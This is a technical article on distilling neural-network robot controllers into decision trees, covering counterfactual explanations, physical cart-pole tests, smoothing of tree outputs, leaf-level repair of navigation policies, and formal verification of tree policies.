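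If an operator asks what would make the thruster reverse, and the program replies that the network returns 5 kN at 35 metres, the reply may be true but doesn't answer the question, because the thruster doesn't reverse there. The program could compare the network's command with the requested one and try the next leaf if they don't match. With this check, a less accurate tree would cause more failed searches but not false explanations.

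The method also cannot guarantee that the counterfactual state it finds is the nearest one. The network might already reverse the thruster at 48 metres, in a small region that the tree does not capture. "The thruster would reverse at 35 metres" would still be true, but an operator could easily conclude that the thruster would keep pushing forward until then. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that another objective might have produced a better counterfactual. Querying the network at, for example, 20 points on the line between the two states takes little compute and could reveal an earlier change on that line, though not one in another direction.

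The distance to a counterfactual could also help developers. Gjærum and colleagues suggest that if a very small change in the state produces a very different command, the network may be unstable there or that region of states may be especially complex. This conclusion is safer when the network's own commands change sharply, because a jump between two leaves might exist only in the tree.

### How fast the explanations are

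In the pendulum task, a network trained with PPO applies a torque to swing a rod upright and keep it there. The torque lies between −2 and 2 newton metres, according to the documentation by Gymnasium, which maintains the benchmark. The network's inputs are the two coordinates of the rod's free end and its angular velocity. Gjærum and colleagues built a new tree for this network and reused the ship's tree from the docking study. They timed the method on 250 states with a laptop processor.

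| | Leaves | Commands | Average time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 220 | 1 | 0.21 s |
| Ship | 312 | 5 | 0.036 s |

The ship's explanations were almost six times as fast as the pendulum's, although its tree has more leaves and outputs. This is surprising because Gjærum and colleagues identify ordering the leaves as the slowest step. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may come from the shapes of the trees or from the optimisation. Gjærum and colleagues suggest ordering only the closest leaves to save time in large trees.

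Explanations for the ship take 0.036 seconds on average, which would fit easily within a 0.2-second control period like the racing kart's. Explanations for the pendulum average 0.21 seconds and would just miss it. In that time, a pendulum turning at 2 radians per second moves 24 degrees, so the explanation would describe a position the rod has already left. A ship moving at one metre per second travels less than 4 centimetres in 0.036 seconds. However, a strict deadline would apply to the slowest case, and an average doesn't show how slow that is.

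Gjærum and colleagues consider both times suitable for an operator because people take longer than a quarter of a second to interpret an explanation. The calculation is fast enough, but the result may be slow to read. They present the ship's counterfactual as a table of changes in the state and the commands, which can contain up to 13 numbers. They say a suitable visualisation would communicate it faster, and they leave tests of whether counterfactuals improve people's understanding to future work.

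### A pendulum that changes length

The free end of the pendulum must stay on a circle. In the benchmark, the rod is one metre long, so the free end's coordinates at angle θ are x = cos θ and y = sin θ. At 30 degrees, they are 0.866 and 0.5. If a counterfactual changed x to 0.5 and kept y the same, the rod would have to be 71 centimetres long. With y at 0.5, the only other possible value of x is −0.866, which mirrors the original position.

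The preference for changing few inputs makes this problem worse, because it favors changing one coordinate over changing both. Querying the network for the action doesn't help. The network returns a torque for the impossible pendulum, so the statement about its output is true. But training never covered such states, so that torque reveals little about how the network handles a real pendulum.

One remedy is to choose inputs that can vary independently. Gjærum and colleagues built another tree using the angle and the angular velocity, and its counterfactuals were always feasible because any angle is possible at any permitted velocity. The program can convert the new angle back into coordinates before querying the network. It must treat angles as circular, since 179 and −179 degrees are only 2 degrees apart.

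The other remedy is to keep the coordinates and add a constraint to the search:

$$x^2+y^2=L^2$$

Here L is the length of the rod. The paper prints L instead of L², which makes no difference for a rod of length 1. The constraint restricts the search to a curved surface within each leaf's box, so a solver for linear problems no longer works. The count of changed inputs also needs adjusting, because one movement of the rod normally changes both coordinates.

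### Why the ship is harder

The ship's inputs depend on each other in more complicated ways. In their docking study, Gjærum and colleagues measure the distance to the berth in two parts, along the ship and across it. If the berth is 100 metres straight ahead and the ship turns 30 degrees on the spot, the distances become 86.6 metres along the ship and 50 metres across it. The direction of the nearest obstacle also changes.

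A counterfactual that changes only the heading difference therefore describes a ship that has moved as well as turned. To keep the berth 100 metres straight ahead, the ship would have to move about 52 metres along a circle around the berth, and it might end up on land. Even in open water, the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle would usually have changed, so a state with the old values would be impossible.

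Gjærum and colleagues expect independent inputs to be much harder to find for the ship than for the pendulum. The berth distances, heading difference and three velocities could in principle be the independent inputs, with the obstacle's distance and direction calculated from a map. But the tree uses both obstacle inputs in its splits and linear functions. Without them, the network could be harder to copy, because the tree would have to reproduce the effect of the harbour's shape from the remaining inputs.

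Linking the obstacle inputs to the ship's position with a constraint is also difficult. As the ship moves, the nearest obstacle can switch from one quay to another, and the direction to it then jumps. In the simulator, the constraint can at least be written down, because five straight lines define the docking area. A real harbour has moored boats and other traffic, and Gjærum and colleagues note that the relevant dependencies may not all be known.

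A simpler fix might work for the simulated harbour. After the search, the program could calculate the correct obstacle inputs for the proposed position, discard positions on land, and give the corrected state to the network. The explanation would then be true and geometrically possible, but the command might no longer differ in the way the user wanted.

The outputs need similar care. If an idle thruster rotates from −90 to 90 degrees, that is the largest possible change in the command under the objective, although the force on the ship stays the same. Comparing total forces and turning moments, as in the docking study, would avoid this problem.

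### Building realistic surroundings

In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, Remman and Lekkas (2025) later studied a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3. Their search itself accounts for feasibility and targets a range of commands instead of the largest change. The robot's network receives 180 distance readings from a rotating laser scanner, plus the distance and direction of its goal, and sets the forward and turning speeds.

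Neighbouring laser readings often come from the same object, so changing them separately produces scenes that couldn't exist. Remman and Lekkas place virtual circles and rectangles around the robot and calculate where the laser beams would hit them. In their tests, they combine these readings with the original ones by keeping the shorter distance for each beam, as if someone had added the objects to the room. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate scenes, searches for one in which the network's commands fall within the requested range. DiCE, an existing program, altered the readings directly and produced scattered values that looked like noise.

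In the first physical test, the goal was straight ahead with no obstacles, and the researchers asked what would make the robot reverse. The four counterfactual scenes they show all have an obstacle directly in front of the robot. When they put a cardboard box in a similar place, the robot began by reversing, as the counterfactual had predicted.

In the second test, a large box stood in front of the robot, which reversed to the left. The researchers asked what would make it drive forward, hoping to cause a crash. One counterfactual scene had more obstacles in front, so they placed a small box slightly to the right of the large one. The robot drove forward at first, but then manoeuvred around both boxes. The counterfactual had correctly predicted the first action but not the rest of the route, because it covered only a single time step. The explanations for the pendulum and the ship have the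 same limit.

The searches took 205.51 and 39.84 seconds, which is far too slow for a moving robot, though a developer could use them. These times are not directly comparable with the tree's, since the ship has eight inputs instead of more than 180 and the computers may have differed. Remman and Lekkas also set the weight for staying close to the original readings to zero in both physical tests, so the scenes, though realistic, were not chosen for being close to those readings.

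### Changing the actions instead of the state

Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, keep the starting state and look for a different sequence of actions that would have earned a higher reward. The new sequence should differ as little as possible from the original. They measure the difference as

$$D=\sum_t\frac{|a_t-a'_t|}{|a_t|+\delta}$$

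where a_t and a′_t are the original and alternative actions at step t, and δ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. They train a policy to balance reward against this distance by trying out actions in a simulator. Since the simulator calculates every later state, the path obeys its physics without extra constraints.

They tested the method on a simulated lunar lander and on insulin doses for virtual diabetes patients. In one example, an hour of treatment had a total reward of 12.8, and an alternative sequence of doses raised it to 13.7 with a distance of 1.13. The alternative sequence also followed a fixed rule for the dose when blood glucose was low. This type of counterfactual can show an engineer how the lander could have landed better. Unlike the LMT, it doesn't explain which features of the state led the original network to act as it did.

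*WhatIf* (2026) applies a related idea to robots that handle objects. After a failed attempt, it estimates the physical conditions and uses a learned world model to predict the results of other actions under the same conditions. The failure is attributed to the choice of action if the best alternative would have done better, and is otherwise considered unavoidable in that situation. For a docking ship that hits the quay, this would distinguish a bad command from an approach that was already too fast to stop, if the world model predicts the ship's motion accurately.

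## A physical cart-pole controlled by a tree

In *Putting the Iterative Training of Decision Trees to the Test*, Engelhardt, Meinen and colleagues (2024) used a tree to control a physical cart-pole, a pole on a motor-driven cart. The docking trees steered only a simulated ship, and in Remman and Lekkas's tests on a physical robot, the network stayed in control. The cart-pole tree scored about as well as the network it copied, but this result comes from only five runs.

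### The rig and the teacher network

The pole is an aluminium rod 975 millimetres long that swings freely from the cart. A motor and belt pull the cart along a track, and software keeps the cart within 390 millimetres of the centre. Each run starts with the pole hanging straight down. The controller must swing it up and then balance it, which is harder than the Cart Pole benchmark, where the pole starts nearly upright.

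Every 0.1 seconds, the controller receives the rod's angle and angular velocity and the cart's position and velocity. It then chooses one of three commands: left, right or no movement. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, and ends early if the cart reaches its limit or the rod spins too fast. After each run, the rig waits 90 seconds for the rod to come to rest. The reward at each step is

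$$r=\tfrac12\,(1-\cos u)\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{y}{390}\right)+r_{\text{bonus}}$$

where u is the rod's angle from the hanging position and y is the cart's position in millimetres. The first term is at most 1, when the rod is upright and the cart is in the centre. The bonus is 10 if the rod is within 5 degrees of upright and almost still, and 0 otherwise. A total score of 7,500 therefore means that the rod stood upright and almost still for about two thirds of the run.

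Simple simulations leave out several difficulties of the physical rig. Its sensors are noisy, wear and play in the mechanism affect how the cart responds, and each command takes effect only after a delay. With a delay of 20 milliseconds, for example, a rod turning at 90 degrees per second moves 1.8 degrees before the command takes effect.

The teacher is a deep Q-network with 4,675 weights. It learned on the same rig in an earlier student project, so its training already included the noise and delay. It scored an average of 7,139 over 100 test runs, with a standard deviation of 1,517.

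### Iterative tree training

The method for fitting the tree comes from Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*. It resembles DAgger, but it builds several trees in each round and selects them by score:

1. Run the teacher, and record the states and its actions.
2. Fit several trees of a fixed depth to all the data so far. Let each tree control the task for a number of runs, and record its average score.
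3. Take the tree with the highest score so far, and select some of the states it visited.
4. Ask the teacher which action it would have taken in those states. Add these pairs to the data, and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree with the highest score from any round.

Building several trees helps because the program for oblique trees starts from random splits, and trees fitted to the same data can vary widely in quality.

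Recordings of a skilled teacher have the distribution shift problem that DAgger addresses. They also contain far too many similar states, because a good controller soon gets the pole upright and keeps it there. An earlier method, from Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues' *Sample-based Rule Extraction for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, had both weaknesses because it fitted trees only to the teacher's runs. It produced no good shallow tree for swinging up a simulated pendulum.

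The 2023 study compared the two methods on seven simulated tasks, using the same number of samples for each. The table shows the smallest depth at which a tree solved each task, meaning its average score reached a set threshold. The study did not test depths above 10.

| Task | Teacher's runs, axis-aligned | Teacher's runs, oblique | Iterative, axis-aligned | Iterative, oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
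| Cart Pole | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Cart Pole with swing-up | over 10 | over 10 | over 10 | 7 |
| Lunar Lander | over 10 | over 10 | over 10 | 2 |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Pendulum | over 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

In the other two tasks, all four combinations needed only one split. Neither the iterative data nor the oblique splits helped much alone, but trees using both solved every task. The iterative method takes longer, mainly because it tests every tree in every round. A full set of Cart Pole experiments took about 34 minutes with this method and 3 minutes with the teacher's runs alone.

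Engelhardt and colleagues also tried querying the teacher on random states. This worked well for Lunar Lander but failed at every tree depth for Acrobot. Some random states are physically impossible, and in others the teacher has never learned how to act.

Many of the trees scored higher than their teachers. In a version of Mountain Car with continuous commands, a tree with one split scored 94.2 and the network 93.5. As the trees got deeper, their scores fell back towards the network's, probably because they copied its small mistakes more closely. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* reports a similar case, a Lunar Lander tree that did much better than its teacher. Engelhardt and colleagues also use the score to measure fidelity, but a tree that outperforms its teacher isn't copying it exactly.

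### Reading an oblique split

Cart Pole shows what oblique splits cost in readability. From an axis-aligned tree, Engelhardt and colleagues derived a rule that anyone can remember. If the pole is turning slower than 0.08 radians per second, push the cart towards the side the pole leans to. Otherwise, push it in the direction the pole is turning. This rule kept the pole up for 499 of 500 steps on average. In a 200-step version of the task, an oblique tree got a perfect score with a single test, which pushes the cart left if

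$$2.788x-1.843v+41.16\theta+1.870\omega<-0.008$$

and right otherwise. Here x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The test is short, but it adds up quantities with different units, so its meaning is hard to see.

If we divide both sides by 41.16, the last two terms on the left become θ + 0.045ω, which is the angle the pole will have in 0.045 seconds if it keeps turning at the same speed. If the pole leans 0.02 radians to the right but is turning left at 0.6 radians per second, it will have passed upright by then. With the cart at rest in the centre, the rule therefore pushes left, although the pole still leans right.

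The largest weight doesn't always belong to the most important input, because weights depend on the units. Engelhardt and colleagues instead measured importance by varying each weight and recording the effect on the score. In a similar one-test tree for Cart Pole, the angle mattered most, and removing the cart's velocity made almost no difference. The order of importance matched the order of the weights by size in this tree, but not in many other cases they examined.

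Some oblique tests have a physical meaning. In a tree for the simulated pendulum, the boundary of the first test is close to ω = −5.3θ near the upright position, and the pendulum moves along this line as it comes to rest. A freely swinging rod with just enough energy to reach the top would follow roughly ω = −3.9θ. Engelhardt and colleagues make the same comparison but drop a factor of √2, so their formula gives about −2.7θ and the match looks worse than it is.

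### Five runs on the rig

For the physical pole, Engelhardt and colleagues built ten oblique trees of depth 10 in each of ten rounds and ran each tree five times. These 500 runs could take up to 26 hours, including pauses. The training data included only the first 350 steps of each run. The teacher typically took about 151 steps to first get the rod upright and almost still, so complete runs would have been mostly balancing. Trees fitted to complete runs failed to swing the rod up.

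The first trees, fitted only to the teacher's runs, rarely got the rod upright. Scores began to rise after round 4 and peaked in round 7, when the best tree averaged 7,595 with a standard deviation of 827. Scores then fell, possibly because of overfitting.

The best tree's average is 456 points above the teacher's, but that doesn't show it's the better controller. An average of five such runs has a standard error of about 370 points. The researchers also chose this tree for its score in the same five runs, which inflates its average. If ten equally good trees varied this much by chance, the best average among them would be about 570 points too high. New runs with the chosen tree would remove this bias.

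Five runs also give little evidence about rare failures. The researchers left eight of the teacher's 100 runs out of the training data, two because the rod never became upright and nearly still, and six because they were outliers. These eight runs averaged about 3,300 points, while the other 92 averaged 7,469. A tree that did equally badly in 8% of its runs would have a 66% chance of having no such run in five attempts.

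The experiment shows that a tree can control a real machine despite noise, delay and mechanical play. It doesn't test whether a tree built in simulation would work on hardware, because both the teacher's training and the recordings took place on this rig. Every run also began from the same position, so the experiment doesn't show how the tree would respond to a push. A machine with more inputs and continuous commands might need a much larger tree.

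The best tree had 600 leaves. Merging neighbouring leaves that gave the same command reduced the number to 498 without changing the tree's behaviour. Its tests and leaves contain 2,983 numbers, 36% fewer than the network has. The tree is still far too large for a person to simulate, and a single path can include ten weighted sums of four inputs. Smaller trees may be possible, since a tree of depth 7 solved the simulated swing-up task. The hardware study measured only performance, not whether the tree's tests help anyone understand the controller.

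### Why constant leaves chatter

Constant leaves were enough on the rig because the teacher has only three commands. When constant leaves copy continuous commands, they can cause chattering, as in Al-Tamari and Kadour's simulated cart-pole. The teacher there, a network trained with TD3 (an improved version of DDPG), could apply any force between −3 and 3.

To see how chattering arises, suppose s combines the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the network applies a force of 10s. Two of the tree's leaves meet at s = 0, returning −0.5 below it and 0.5 above it. At s = 0.002, the network applies a force of 0.02, while the tree applies 0.5, 25 times as much. This pushes the pole past upright, so s becomes negative and the tree applies −0.5. Neither leaf can return the small force that would let the pole settle, so the force keeps reversing.

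Al-Tamari and Kadour report that the pole swung between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians. They also state that a run ends if the angle exceeds 0.209 radians, yet every run lasted the full 1,000 steps. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the size of the swing is uncertain.

On a real robot, each reversal of the force puts a load on the motor and gears. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn of severe wear, although they tested the tree only in simulation. Rapid switching also wastes energy. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues trained networks to change their commands more smoothly, which cut a real quadrotor drone's power consumption by almost 80%.

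### Linear leaves, blending and filters

A linear leaf covering the upright position would remove the chattering in this example, because it could return 0.02 at s = 0.002, just as the network does. Trees with linear leaves also need far fewer regions to balance the pole. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), trees with 32 constant leaves, trained directly by reinforcement learning, scored 984 out of 1,000 at balancing a simulated pole, while trees with only two linear leaves scored 1,000. Constant-leaf trees copied from a network scored 777 with DAgger and 155 without it. These scores reflect how long the pole stayed up, so they don't measure chattering directly.

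The remaining jumps between linear leaves can be much smaller. If two leaves return 0.30 and 0.36 at their boundary, the command jumps by 0.06 instead of 1.0. This causes chattering only if the robot stays near the boundary.

Sensor noise also makes commands jitter. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, limit the rate at which a command a can change by

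$$\left\|\frac{da}{dt}\right\|\le\left\|J\,\frac{ds}{dt}\right\|+\|J\|\left\|\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt}\right\|$$

where s is now the full state, ε is the sensor noise and J contains the slopes of the commands with respect to the inputs. Within a leaf of an LMT, J is simply the leaf's coefficients. With a slope of 10, a measurement error of 0.002 changes the force by 0.02. A constant leaf has a slope of zero, so it ignores small errors until one of them crosses a threshold. At the boundary in the example, the force then jumps by 1.0.

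To avoid jumps altogether, Schöne and colleagues blend neighbouring leaves with a weight that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 at each split:

$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(s-c)}},\qquad a=(1-g)\,a_{\text{left}}+g\,a_{\text{right}}$$

Here s is the quantity the split tests, c is its threshold and κ sets how abrupt the change is. This works even with constant leaves. Blending −0.5 and 0.5 with κ = 40 gives a slope of 10 at s = 0, the same as the network's. But a small κ makes the leaves overlap so much that the tree cannot follow sharp changes, especially in deeper trees. Schöne and colleagues tested the method on regression problems, not on robots.

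Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest passing the tree's output through a low-pass filter, which suppresses rapid changes but adds a delay. For example, a filter could combine 80% of the previous command with 20% of the tree's new output. If the tree switches from −0.5 to 0.5, the filtered force stays negative for another three steps, during which an unstable pole could fall further. The active leaf also no longer fully explains the command, because earlier outputs affect it too.

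*ZAPS-DA* (Shamass, 2026) largely avoids this delay by filtering actions during training, when the filter can use later actions as well as earlier ones. A separate network then learns to output the smoothed actions directly. In one driving simulator, this reduced steering jitter by a factor of 14 to 21 but lowered the reward by 6.3%. Engineers could also fit a tree to the smoothed actions, although its output would still jump if its leaves were constant.

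### The shortage of hardware tests

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put another distilled tree in control of a physical robot. Al-Tamari and Kadour leave hardware tests to future work. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* describes an earlier demonstration in which a tree with linear leaves drove one of 14 robot cars on a figure-of-eight course, while a display highlighted the active path through the tree. However, this tree was trained directly by reinforcement learning rather than distilled from a network, and the paper reports no scores or failure counts for the demonstration.

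Testing a controller only in simulation isn't enough, because it can still fail on a physical robot. Ahn and colleagues trained a neural network to move the end of a robot arm to a target and keep it within 10 centimetres for one second. The network always succeeded in simulation, but on the physical arm its movements oscillated more, and it succeeded for only 3 of 36 targets. A network trained to keep successive commands similar succeeded for 26. A tree that accurately copied the first network would probably make the arm oscillate too, so it makes sense to smooth the teacher's commands before fitting the tree.

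## Mobile robots: repairing and verifying a policy through its tree

When a tree controls a robot, an engineer can change one leaf without changing the rest of the policy. A program can also check every leaf for dangerous actions. Both are harder with a network, where each weight affects the output in many states. Most work on repairing and checking distilled trees builds on VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018).

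### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

VIPER follows the same rounds as DAgger and uses CART to build the trees. The difference is that it fits each tree to a weighted sample of the data. The chance of drawing a recorded state s is proportional to

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

V(s) is the teacher's expected return from s. The second term is its expected return if it takes the worst action once and then continues as usual. The weight is therefore the largest loss in expected return that a single wrong action in s could cause.

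Suppose a robot in an empty hall has Q-values of 10.0 for driving straight, 9.9 for turning left and 9.8 for turning right. This state has a weight of 0.2. With a pedestrian just ahead, the Q-values are −14 for driving straight, 6 for turning left and 5 for turning right, so the weight is 20. If the recordings contain 1,000 hall states and 10 pedestrian states, the pedestrian states make up about 1% of the data but half of the weighted sample. A tree of limited size will then use more of its splits to choose the right action in the pedestrian states.

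The weight is the same for harmless and disastrous mistakes in the same state. Turning right to avoid the pedestrian would reduce the expected return by only 1, but it counts as heavily as driving on, which would reduce it by 20. The exact loss is V(s) − Q(s, a), where a is the action the tree chooses, but a program can calculate the simpler weight before building the tree.

PPO doesn't produce a Q-function, so for networks trained with it, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability. If the most likely action has a probability of 0.9 and the least likely 0.001, the weight is ln 900, or about 6.8. This weight measures how much more probable the first action is than the second, which may differ from how much the choice affects the reward. A network could assign a probability close to 1 to passing a pillar on the left even if the right side were just as safe.

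Bastani and colleagues prove a guarantee for Q-DAgger, a more general version of the method. After enough rounds, Q-DAgger very probably finds a policy whose expected return over T steps is at most about Tε below the teacher's, where ε is the weighted training error. DAgger's bound is uTε, and u can be as large as T if one mistake loses all later rewards. The proof requires a convex loss, which decision trees don't have, so it doesn't cover VIPER's trees. The bound also applies only to expected return, so a policy that meets it could still occasionally crash.

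The weighting made trees much smaller in practice. On Atari Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of images, VIPER reached a perfect score with 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees still fall short of the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

### Turning a navigation network into a tree

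In *XAI-N*, Roth, Liang and Manocha (2021) applied a version of VIPER to the Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. They used PPO in simulated scenes of increasing difficulty to train a network to reach a goal without hitting people or obstacles.

The robot's laser scanner measures 512 distances over an arc of 240 degrees. A program converts them into a fan-shaped obstacle grid of 70 cells, with ten directions and seven distance bands. The network receives the grids from the current and the two previous time steps, the distance and direction of the goal, and its own previous action, for a total of 213 inputs. It chooses one of six actions: drive straight, drive while turning left or right, rotate left or right on the spot, or stop. The tree takes the same inputs, and each leaf contains one of these actions.

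In *MSVIPER*, Roth, Liang and colleagues (2022) later recorded the network in several simulated scenarios instead of one, so that the data covered more kinds of obstacles. In obstacle avoidance, this reduced the tree from 2,651 nodes to 411 and raised its average reward per step from 0.23 to 0.30, slightly above the network's 0.29. In a harder task, the robot must leave a room, find a particular person in a warehouse and follow them. The new tree for this task had 1,681 nodes and an average reward of 0.19, about twice the single-scenario tree's but well below the network's 0.464.

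Both studies describe a procedure that is simpler than VIPER's because the network controls the robot in every recorded run. The published MSVIPER algorithm also draws its sample at random, without VIPER's weights.

### Finding and editing the faulty leaves

A robot freezes if it stops in front of obstacles that aren't moving, because its inputs soon stop changing and the tree keeps choosing to stop. Roth and colleagues' program finds the leaves responsible by using the path to each leaf to work out which states the leaf covers. It flags a leaf if the action is to stop and those states include scenes where the obstacles are still or nearly still. It then replaces the action with a rotation away from the side with more obstacles. As the robot turns, its inputs change and it can reach a leaf with a different action.

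A tree 16 levels deep tests at most 16 of the 213 inputs on any path, and many leaves therefore cover both still and moving obstacles. The program flags these leaves too, so the edited robot may start rotating when it should wait for someone to pass.

The program has a tolerance for how many grid cells may show movement. In the printed pseudocode, a leaf qualifies only if the number of moving cells is below the tolerance. A tolerance of 0, which according to the text requires perfect stillness, would therefore flag no leaves. Changing "below" to "at or below" would fix this.

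Oscillation, in which the robot keeps turning left and right as it passes an obstacle, develops over several steps and is hard to detect from one leaf. Roth and colleagues ran the tree in simulation for 20 episodes and recorded which leaves were active whenever the last five steps showed oscillation. The program can give such a leaf a slower action, or split the leaf so that only the states where oscillation occurred get the slower action. In the reported test, it changed whole leaves without splitting them.

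On rough ground, the fault was vibration, which Roth and colleagues measured from the robot's roll and pitch speeds over the last four time steps. To reduce it, they could change the thresholds in the tree's tests on these speeds or choose slower actions for the leaves below those tests.

None of these edits requires retraining, but someone has to define each fault precisely enough for a program to find it. Most of the trees were too large to repair by reading them from top to bottom.

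### What the edits achieved

The table shows the oscillation repair from the 2021 study. Roth and colleagues tested all three policies in a simulated scenario that none of them had encountered in training.

| | Network | Tree | Edited tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step | 0.226 | −0.276 | 0.241 |
| Runs with a crash | 0% | 67% | 4% |
| Runs with oscillation | 100% | 95% | 6% |
| Average length of oscillation (m) | 8.07 | 1.73 | 1.33 |

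The robot never crashed when the network controlled it, but it crashed in two thirds of the runs with the tree copied from that network. Roth and colleagues attribute this to imperfect imitation. Changing 11 nodes to reduce oscillation also removed most of the crashes, perhaps because slower movements gave the robot more time to react. With the edited tree, the robot moved more smoothly than with the network and earned slightly more reward, but it still crashed in 4% of runs, which could easily outweigh the benefit of a smoother path near pedestrians.

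The next table lists the other repairs from both studies.

| Fault | Nodes in tree | Nodes changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing, 2021 | 621 | 30 | 28% of runs | 0% |
| Blocking a person's way, 2021 | 1,559 | 381 | 0.7% | 0% |
| Freezing, 2022 | 319 | 12 | 100% of runs | 5% |
| Oscillation indoors, 2022 | 1,429 | 11 | 96% | 6% |
| Vibration outdoors, 2022 | 17 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
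| Oscillation outdoors, 2022 | 17 | 2 | 0.092 | 0.076 |

The indoor oscillation results from the two studies are so similar that they may come from the same experiment. Outdoors, the improvements were smaller, at 9% for vibration and 17% for oscillation. The outdoor tree has only eight tests and nine leaves, so it is the only tree here that a person could work through by hand.

Removing the blocking made the robot's average path 83% longer. To do it, the program changed about half of the tree's leaves, which is closer to writing a new policy than to repairing the old one. Roth and colleagues argue that the longer path can be worthwhile when a robot works near people.

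In the 2022 study, they also ran trees on a Jackal and a TurtleBot in rooms with furniture and moving people, and on a larger Clearpath Husky outdoors. They don't say how many runs the percentages are based on or give separate figures for the physical robots. The number of runs matters most for results of 0%. If a robot never freezes in 100 runs, for example, its true freezing rate could still be almost 3%.

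### Proving that a tree is safe

Formal verification can cover every starting state in a given set, including those that no test run reaches. Bastani and colleagues verified a tree for a toy version of Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen must catch a bouncing ball. The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in 50 test games.

The movements of the ball and paddle are piecewise linear, so "the ball gets past the paddle" can be written as a combination of linear inequalities. Bastani and colleagues gave this combination to Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy it. If none exist, the tree cannot lose. Checking 40 steps is enough, because by then the ball must either have passed the paddle or be on its way back up, and the same argument applies to its next descent.

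Z3 found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate, miss it and lose the game. Bastani and colleagues added one node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in those states, and Z3 then proved that the edited tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds. Roth and colleagues report only test runs for their edited trees. A proof would have needed equations for how the robot and the people around it move.

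For a cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, tried to verify 200 steps of the Cart Pole benchmark with a different method:

1. Start with a box that contains all the possible starting states.
2. Cut the box at the tree's thresholds, so that each piece lies in one leaf and has one action.
3. Calculate a new box that contains every state each piece could reach in one step.
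4. Stop if any new box includes a fallen pole or a cart outside the track. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Axis-aligned splits suit this method because cutting a box along them always produces smaller boxes. The new boxes in step 3 can be slightly too large, so a tree that passes is certainly safe under the model, but a safe tree might also fail.

König and colleagues built 21 trees with VIPER, and none passed verification. For 20 of them, they found actual runs that failed before step 200. One tree had a near-perfect average score and failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 0.01% chance of revealing that fault.

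VESPA improves a tree by tracing each failure it finds back to earlier states and training the tree further from there. König and colleagues tested this on trees trained directly by reinforcement learning. In a version of Mountain Car with continuous commands, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably reaches the hilltop within 200 steps, compared with 46 when the further training began from ordinary starting states. In Cart Pole, the average number of verified steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. VESPA requires retraining and an exact model of the task, neither of which Roth and colleagues' edits need.

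### Verifying drones that communicate

*MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to several agents acting together. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal combined distillation with verification for teams of simulated drones. The drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, exchange messages and try to capture three targets.

Each drone's network chooses one of five actions. Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 state-action pairs from teams of five drones and used CART to fit a tree for each drone. Trees that used the drones' 14 raw measurements matched the network's action in only 78.2% of test states. With 50 inputs designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received, agreement rose to 97.9%.

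They translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates how likely events are in a system with random changes. They checked 18 properties, and the trees met 16, including all five safety properties. The table compares some of the results with 10,000 simulated runs of the original networks.

| Property | Requirement | Trees in PRISM | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
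| A drone leaves the area | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones keep their distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Team captures at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Team captures all three targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The trees also failed a requirement that the drones take on different roles. The whole check took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

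These results are weaker than the proof for toy Pong. To keep the calculation manageable, Farooq and Iqbal checked drones in pairs and used 1,000 recorded runs to estimate how the other drones behave. They also assumed that each drone sometimes takes a random action instead of the one in its leaf. They don't claim that the resulting probabilities are safe upper limits.

### What a proof about the tree means for the network

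If the network stays in control, a proof about the tree doesn't guarantee how the robot will behave. Farooq and Iqbal show that if the tree and network disagree in a fraction ε of states, the network's probability of an accident over H steps is at most the tree's probability plus Hε. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, Hε is 4.2, which makes this worst-case bound uninformative, since a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee a collision probability below 1%, the trees would have to agree with the networks in more than 99.996% of states.

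The evidence about the networks therefore comes from the simulations, which Farooq and Iqbal could have run without any trees. The trees are still useful for locating the risk. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells, which helps explain why the collision figures match so well.

A fault in the tree isn't always a fault in the network either. Z3 found a toy Pong game that the tree lost, but the original network didn't lose from the same start. Bastani and colleagues could not rule out that the network had other faults.

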